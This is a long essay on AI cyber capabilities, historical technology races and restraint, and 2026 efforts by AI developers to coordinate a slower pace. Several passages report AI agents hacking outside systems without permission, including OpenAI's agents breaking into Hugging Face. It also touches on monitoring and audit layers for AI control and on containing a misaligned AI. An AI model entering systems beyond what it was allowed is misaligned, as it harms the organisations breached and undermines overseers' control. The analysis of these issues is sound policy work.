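Nobody planned for programming to come before alignment, but Anthropic did plan the order in which people would get one dangerous ability. In early 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers could use this ability to break into systems, while defenders could use it to fix the flaws first.

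Anthropic first ran its own tests, in which Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws over several weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Eleven partners could use the model to examine their own software. They included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI but also maintains software that billions of people use. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and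 promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. It also admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

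A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a wider programme with three levels of access. Approved security professionals in the programme can use its models with fewer blocks on hacking. Part of the defenders' advantage now depends on everyone else being unable to get around those blocks.

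How long Anthropic's head start lasted depends on whether it is measured against closed or open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same spring, so Anthropic was never far ahead of its closest competitor. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, can restrict how people use its models. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

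In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter gap of about three months across abilities in general. Six to seven months after 7 April is October or early November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a gap similar to Barry's. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well on three simulated computer networks as the model Anthropic released in June. Moonshot's weights came out five months later, in November.

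### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By June, according to Anthropic, the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have limited time to deal with thousands of reports from a model.

AI can do some of this work too. Many Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to write fixes and check new code for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic was also talking to other organisations about how to review and repair open-source software on a much larger scale.

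Publishing a fix can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and anyone can read it to see what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time both to write a fix and to get it onto people's computers.

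In October, as open-weight models were catching up, so many critical flaws became public that people in the industry called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment the dangers started to materialise. He also thought the strain on security teams could be a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. Both views could be right. Without the head start, attackers might have found many of the same flaws first, but nobody knows how many.

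### Proofs that software is safe

Mathematical proof can show that a program is free of some kinds of flaw, which fixing flaws one at a time never can. Someone states precisely what the program must never do, such as read memory it isn't authorized to access, and then writes a proof that it cannot do so. A simple, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof can cover every input within its limits, including ones that nobody has thought of.

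Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. AI is reducing that work, because a model that can help write a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis can also help write proofs about programs. A proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs, or dangers that the people stating the property left out.

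A user doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker would reject a false one. This avoids the difficulty in Epoch AI's test, where people had to check the models' claims by hand. People still have to check that the proof covers the right property, but reading a short statement is much easier than searching a whole program for flaws.

These proofs are hard to classify under a policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. They are clearly protective, but they are becoming easier to produce because AI has got better at programming and mathematics, which has also made it better at attacking software. If a sponsor had held back those general abilities to delay AI hacking, it would have delayed the proofs as well. Bostrom worried about this kind of coupling between technologies, but in this case work on a dangerous ability brought a safeguard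 closer.

A developer can still choose how to use these abilities. For example, it can use computing power on proofs before it sells access to the features attackers most want, and a sponsor can pay for proofs of the software that hospitals and power stations use. Proofs may also favour defenders in the long run, because fixing one flaw leaves an attacker free to look for another, while a sound proof rules out a whole class of flaws until someone changes the program.

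Proofs of this kind do little for alignment itself, because nobody can yet state "pursues the goals its developers intended" precisely enough for a computer to check. The proofs could still make it harder for a misaligned AI to break out of the software that contains it.

### How long a developer can keep the order

Anthropic controlled who used Mythos Preview first, but not when rivals would build something similar. Its head start over attackers lasted until the first comparable model without effective safeguards became available. The length of this head start depended on Anthropic's lead over other developers, whether those developers restricted their own models, and whether anyone stole or copied Anthropic's. For software flaws in 2026, it lasted around seven months.

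Whether seven months is enough depends on the slowest step in the defence. Suppose it takes one month to find a flaw, one to confirm it, two to write a fix and five to get the fix to users, nine in all. A model that finds flaws instantly would cut the total only to eight months, which is still too long, while automatic updates that reach users in two months instead of five would cut it to six. A developer in this position would do more good by paying for faster updates than by finding more flaws.

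Faster AI progress makes it harder for defenders to keep up. If open-weight models stay seven months behind while progress doubles in speed, defenders will have to prepare for twice as large an increase in attackers' abilities during each seven-month head start. AI can help write the fixes, but hospitals and power companies may still take as long as before to install them.

Glasswing was also a form of restraint that required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic gave away a lot of computing time, but it kept training new models, planned to charge participants once their free use ran out, and gained publicity. Altman had dismissed the company's approach as "fear-based marketing". Holding back automated research until alignment is reliable would require a much larger sacrifice, because a developer would give up the tool that helps it keep its lead. The developer might also have to wait years,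 since nobody knows how long the alignment work will take.

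## Earlier technologies: races, lock-in and restraint

Frontier developers have made and revised safety promises only since 2023, but people have raced to build dangerous technologies, or agreed not to, for much longer. Seven earlier cases bear on AI: two races driven by beliefs about a rival, one technology that its sponsor made dominant, and four attempts at restraint. Useful questions for each case are who competed, what they believed about their rivals, who sponsored which version, whether anyone could check that others were holding back, and what happened.

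### The race against a German bomb

Physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States urged both governments to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of this fear among American scientists to mid-1942, as they became convinced that a bomb was feasible. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists had got as far as his own. His warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

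At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Each side assumed that the other shared its view of the problem, so the Americans, who thought a bomb was feasible, imagined a German project ahead of theirs, and the Germans saw no American project to worry about. From then on the United States had no rival to race, but its leaders took more than two years to be sure of that.

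British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany's atomic work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while some evidence still suggested otherwise, such as reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves still seems to have had some doubt until the spring of 1945.

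By that time the project had other purposes. According to Wellerstein, the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that colleagues who had joined because of Germany most often stayed to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

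The war with Japan was still going on, so nobody can tell whether a peacetime project would have continued after the same news. But it would be unwise to assume that a race ends when one side learns that the other isn't competing.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the American scare that followed to the impression these feats made on analysts, politicians and the public. Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasts made the scare worse. An official 1959 US estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later.

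In April 1960 a group of American analysts reported finding only one operational Soviet missile site, the test range at Tyuratam. John F. Kennedy nevertheless campaigned for president that year on closing the missile gap. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. As with Compton, those most worried about the rival also stood to gain from a bigger programme, though they may have been sincere. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates reasonable but wrong.

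Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Soviet launchers were so large that photographs should have shown them easily, but officials found none in the pictures they examined in early 1961. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the thing would be easy to see. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a large programme. If photographs would reveal it 90 percent of the time, finding nothing cuts the chance to about 9 percent. If they would reveal it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 41 percent. Groves was closer to the second case, since a research programme can fit into a few laboratories.

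By September 1961, analysts had identified deployment sites for the first time. They considered their new estimate to be on "firmer ground" than any before it, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). They now believed the Soviet Union had no more than 25 missiles, which was still several times the true number.

Better information corrected the belief within four years, but the race continued. The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967, though it might have built many of them without the scare. The Soviet Union then built up a large force of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

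### From submarines to power stations

Beliefs about rivals also affected which kind of nuclear reactor the world adopted. In the 1950s, Britain and France favoured gas-cooled reactors, Canada worked on heavy-water reactors, and the United States had a head start in light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

That head start came from the US Navy. Its reactor programme, under Hyman Rickover, chose light-water reactors for submarines, largely because these reactors can be compact. The first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955. The government wanted a civilian power station before the Soviet Union and Britain took the lead, and the Navy's design was closest to ready. Rickover's team oversaw the first full-scale American station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957.

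*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses the history of light-water reactors as an example of lock-in through increasing returns. Engineers learned most about the design they built most, so each light-water reactor made the next one more attractive. Manufacturers also helped, as the theory of sponsorship predicts. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete power stations at fixed prices, lost heavily on them and won the market. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Nearly two thirds of all reactors ever built descend from an early Westinghouse design, although Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed poised to dominate.

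Cowan writes that people consider light water inferior to other designs. This is hard to judge because engineers have spent decades improving it and far less time on the alternatives. It also isn't clearly more dangerous. A light-water core overheats quickly if it loses its cooling, as happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but graphite, which many rival designs used, burned at Windscale in 1957 and at Chernobyl in 1986. The history shows that a sponsor pursuing a different goal can determine which design a whole industry develops first. The Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and nobody compared the designs for safety near cities before light water was far ahead.

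### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning larger battleships than ever, and none of them could easily afford the race. In 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited all five countries' fleets.

| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
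| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the largest ships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength, but American codebreakers read the instructions to Japan's diplomats and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent, so the American negotiators held out. This is a rare case in which one side knew almost exactly what its rival would accept. The navies scrapped dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years.

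The treaty provided no inspectors. A rival would almost certainly notice a battleship under construction, since building one takes years in a large shipyard, but it couldn't measure the ship's weight from a distance. The treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000. Italy and Japan both built cruisers well over the limit and declared them as 10,000 tons. The United States stretched a clause that allowed extra protection against air attack to justify two carriers of about 36,000 tons, though conversions were normally limited to 33,000.

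The navies also competed in whatever the treaty didn't restrict. It set no limit on the number of cruisers, so they built many at the maximum permitted size, until a second treaty in 1930 restricted cruisers in the three largest fleets. Japan, where many officers resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. The next year it began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, hidden behind screens. The limits on battleships had lasted about 14 years, a long time for an agreement between rivals about their most prized weapon.

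### Biologists pause their own work

In 1974 only a small number of laboratories competed in genetic engineering, and many of their leaders knew one another. Scientists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about creating bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. That July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

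The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, and to keep some experiments off limits. Some work had to wait for a safeguard, a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) certified one in 1976. This was a small-scale sequencing agreement, in which risky work waits for a safeguard, and it worked because the safeguard took only months to develop.

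Nobody inspected the laboratories, but scientists had little to gain from cheating. They had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, and publishing would have revealed the offence. The NIH, which sponsored much of the American research, could also withdraw funding.

Those conditions soon weakened. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976, and several teams raced to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 a university laboratory in San Francisco used a carrier for DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Its researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The breach was minor, but it came soon after the work began to offer money and credit for being first. Many scientists already thought the rules too strict, and the NIH relaxed them over the following years.

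### A ban without inspectors

The scientists at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off their agenda. Governments seemed to have dealt with them already. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The convention has no inspectors either. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were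 still making biological weapons too. They were mistaken, as Compton had been, and the treaty provided for no inspections that could have corrected them.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected that the anthrax came from a biological weapons programme, but they had no proof of the programme's scale until a scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

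The United States could give up biological weapons on its own because it lost little by doing so. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that germs, which are slow and hard to aim, were of much military use. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. Both states signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but only the United States complied.

### Mirror life

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Many of life's molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things use mainly one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium, and few natural predators could digest it.

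In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists called on others not to create mirror organisms. Some of the group had planned to work towards mirror cells themselves. Scientists in other countries have since taken up the subject, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The competitors are therefore mostly potential ones, and many of them agree that such organisms should not be made. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone shares his view.

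Even so, Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, so scientists have to decide which steps towards a living mirror cell are too dangerous. In June, Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reported that some want a ban or heavy restrictions. In October, *The Economist* called for limits before the technology exists, according to Life.ru's *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (2026). For now, scientists' restraint seems to be mainly voluntary.

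Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Detection would help with an early response, but it can't reveal a laboratory still trying to make mirror organisms.

### How common is restraint?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that it is common to hold a technology back. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Without any treaty, very different countries have also avoided genetically altering people, even though doing so might make a country more competitive.

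Technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Grace also doubts that AI is an arms race in the usual sense. As in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the type of game depends on the chance that building AI destroys everything. With payoffs she made up, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45 percent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, neither side should build it, whatever the other does.

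In another of her models, a player does best to put everything into safety and let a racing rival win. She assumes that unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI. Under these assumptions, making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the rival using the safety work and having tolerable aims, and racing governments doubt both.

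The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, collects historical cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have studied: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and might bring benefits a thousand times as large by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Large countries hold back because they don't know that the risks are small, and most climate scientists oppose the research that could show whether they are.

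Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from the three cases, though he calls some of these lessons very speculative. He thinks scientists have particular influence while a technology is young. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators lean towards caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself, just as adoption does in lock-in. From about 1970, tighter rules and public opposition led companies to build fewer reactors, so they learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further orders.

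### When little is lost

These examples refute the claim that people always build what they can profit from. They are much weaker evidence that people could hold back AI, because restraint is easiest when people give up little by it, so most successful examples will be of that kind.

Suppose people try to restrain 100 technologies. Ninety offer little to those who would have to give them up, and restraint works for 80 percent of these. The other ten offer a great deal, and restraint works for 10 percent. That makes 73 successes, all but one of which involve a technology that offered little. Someone who applied the overall success rate of 73 percent to a very profitable technology would overestimate the chance of restraining it by a factor of about seven.

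The large sums in the AI Impacts cases may not answer this objection, because they mostly measure benefits to society. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason for doubt. Clean air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, and a drug company could not have charged for most of the lives that a faster vaccine trial would have saved. He expects AI developers to capture the value of their technology more easily. Investors' valuation of Anthropic in November supports his expectation.

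Partly successful restraint may also be too little. Korzekwa shares Bostrom's worry about technologies for which a single breach is enough to cause disaster. If one powerful AI could endanger the whole world, restraint as strong as the world has applied to nuclear power would at best give people time to develop a safeguard.

The Washington treaty is the best counterexample to the selection problem. Battleships were the core of naval power, and a country that gave them up alone would have lost a great deal. But each country gave up ships only because its rivals did too, so their relative positions changed little and they all saved money. Restraint therefore depends on how much a competitor loses compared with its rivals, which can be small even when the technology is valuable. It also requires that each competitor be able to see that the others have stopped.

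### The cases compared with AI

| Case | Who competed | Beliefs about rivals | Who sponsored what | Could anyone check restraint? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States and Britain against Germany | That Germany was probably ahead, which was false | Governments, a bomb | Not until troops reached German laboratories | The project outlived its rival |
| Missile gap | United States and Soviet Union | That the Soviet Union was far ahead, which was false | Governments, long-range missiles | Yes, by satellite from about 1961 | The belief changed, but both sides kept building |
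| Light-water reactors | Makers of several designs | That other countries might lead in civil power | The US Navy, a submarine reactor | Nobody attempted restraint | The Navy's choice became dominant |
| Washington treaty | Five navies | That rivals would build if not bound | Governments, battleships | The number of ships, but not their weight | About 14 years of limits, with cheating |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | That colleagues would comply | Public funders, research | Partly, through publication and funding | A pause of seven months, then rules |
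| Biological weapons | United States and Soviet Union | Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating | Governments, weapons | No | A huge secret programme |
| Mirror life | Few, and only potential | That most scientists agree | Research funders, mirror molecules | Barely | Nobody has built it so far |

Like Compton, AI developers have to guess at work their rivals keep secret. They also have careers and investments in AI that would remain if the original reason to race disappeared. But they know far more about one another than Compton knew about Germany, because they can test each other's products. Satellites can see the largest installations, as in the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. Korzekwa notes that it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

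The early success of AI models for programming resembles the reactor case, because these models attracted customers and helped to build their own successors before anyone had compared them with a safer approach. If developers or governments agreed on limits, they would probably face the same problem that the Washington treaty had with cruisers, because a limit on one measure, such as the size of a training run, would push effort towards whatever was left unrestricted.

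AI researchers also resemble the biologists of 1974 in some ways. Many know one another, and more than a thousand have signed a call for the means to slow down. But the biologists stopped before there was an industry to oppose them, while frontier AI companies already have shareholders, so the insulin race of 1977 is the closer parallel. AI is also like biological weapons in that the same equipment serves harmless and dangerous purposes, which makes restraint difficult. As with mirror life, some of the people best placed to build the dangerous version are warning against it, but holding back on mirror bacteria does not yet lose anyone customers. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, when governments had no products to sell.

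## Attempts by AI developers to slow down together

OpenAI made the first promise of this kind in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory with no products to sell. It published a charter explaining what it would do if a rival was close to building transformative AI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

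In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise would be very valuable. A runner-up that is happy for the leader to win has an enmity of zero, so the leader can take every precaution even with a tiny lead.

The weakness is that OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough, shared its values and was close to success. In a close race, OpenAI could also believe it was ahead. Suppose OpenAI and a careful rival each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the example trigger, but OpenAI can argue that it is just as likely to get there first. The promise is clearest when one project is far ahead, but that is also when the race is safest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

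By 2026, the conditions for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival no longer looked remote. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, so it is at least a plausible candidate for that rival. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it can deny that the conditions hold.

### The pause letter of 2023

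In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent experts could audit.

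More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. In July Musk launched a competitor, xAI.

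The US government asked AI companies for voluntary commitments rather than imposing a moratorium. Seven leading companies made commitments in July 2023, and eight more followed in September (White House, 2023). The companies agreed to measures such as testing their models before release, but none agreed to slow down.

Amodei objected to the letter's timing, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying. His objection doesn't settle whether developers would have stopped at a better time. A developer that stopped alone would have lost ground to Google and xAI, and it had no assurance from the letter that they would stop too.

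### What 1,386 employees asked for

Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds itself revived the debate. The title of Fudan University's analysis described the report as a call for a pause, but Amodei wrote in November that he continued to think stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic did not pause in June, when it filed a draft of its share offering and released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in its most capable class, according to The Decoder.

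*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of July, asks for the tools to slow down rather than for a pause. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. They agree that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and political tools for a joint slowdown.

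John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge, which in game theory means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Developers in a stag hunt need reassurance that their rivals will also cooperate, and a public list of signatories that includes rivals' senior researchers gives them some of it.

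Some signatories had reservations. Sutskever thought the plan could work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the US government got involved. All of them commented in a personal capacity, so their comments did not commit their companies to anything.

The statement addressed a government that was reluctant to slow anyone down. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Trump had cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. In June he signed a version under which companies could voluntarily share their most capable cyber models with the government. The signed order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in a leaked draft. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to objections from the industry,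 including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: the recent acceleration of AI research and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What it would do |
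|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Give outsiders employee-like access so that they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies, with government support | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian governments | Extend the limits as far as governments can verify them |

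Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which he said it would take whatever its rivals did, and he asked governments to require it of those rivals. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise about speed, but they do not slow the company down. The second step would slow development, but Amodei proposed no particular limit, and he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult.

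He hopes that pacing could give alignment research "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He also thinks developers could coordinate this without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead. Developers could plausibly keep their commercial advantage if every American company slows down equally. Whether the United States keeps its lead depends on what China does, or on whether the United States can slow China by other means.

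Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slower pace the same day. In 2023, only Musk among them had backed a pause. But a developer gives up little by voicing support, and in both of the payoff tables near the start, it does better if its rival takes care, whether or not it takes care itself. It therefore has a reason to encourage restraint even if it plans to show none. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about the stag hunt in 1990. Rivals learn more about a developer's intentions when it gives something up.

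### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits.

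| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and use, and make sure they don't hack systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
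| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes any problems |

The clause about hacking was a response to real accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

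A company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, so the accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. The accord does not include a pause, but its outside checks are much like those the 2023 letter called on companies to develop during one.

The audits also do little to reassure rivals. The auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board, so a competitor learns about problems only if the developer chooses to publish them. A published report would cover whether OpenAI's safety controls work, but Google still wouldn't know whether OpenAI was holding back, which it would need to know in most of the models of pacing above.

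Internal checks have already failed at least once. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the report appeared halfway through Altman's speech at an event where OpenAI was launching more autonomous products. The executives might have dismissed warnings from a second internal team too. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to make warnings harder to ignore, but the same executives can still influence which auditor the company hires.

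Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had complied. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the move towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions open.

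The companies did not agree on dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

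These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also has a month after hiring an auditor to settle the internal standards for its controls, so it could write standards that it already meets.

At the signing, Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Although Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, he told reporters that the companies needed to work together to win the AI race "and win safely".

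### Speed limits in law

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI could not completely take over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The first three principles resemble the accord but would be law. The accord does not cover the other two, which concern speed.

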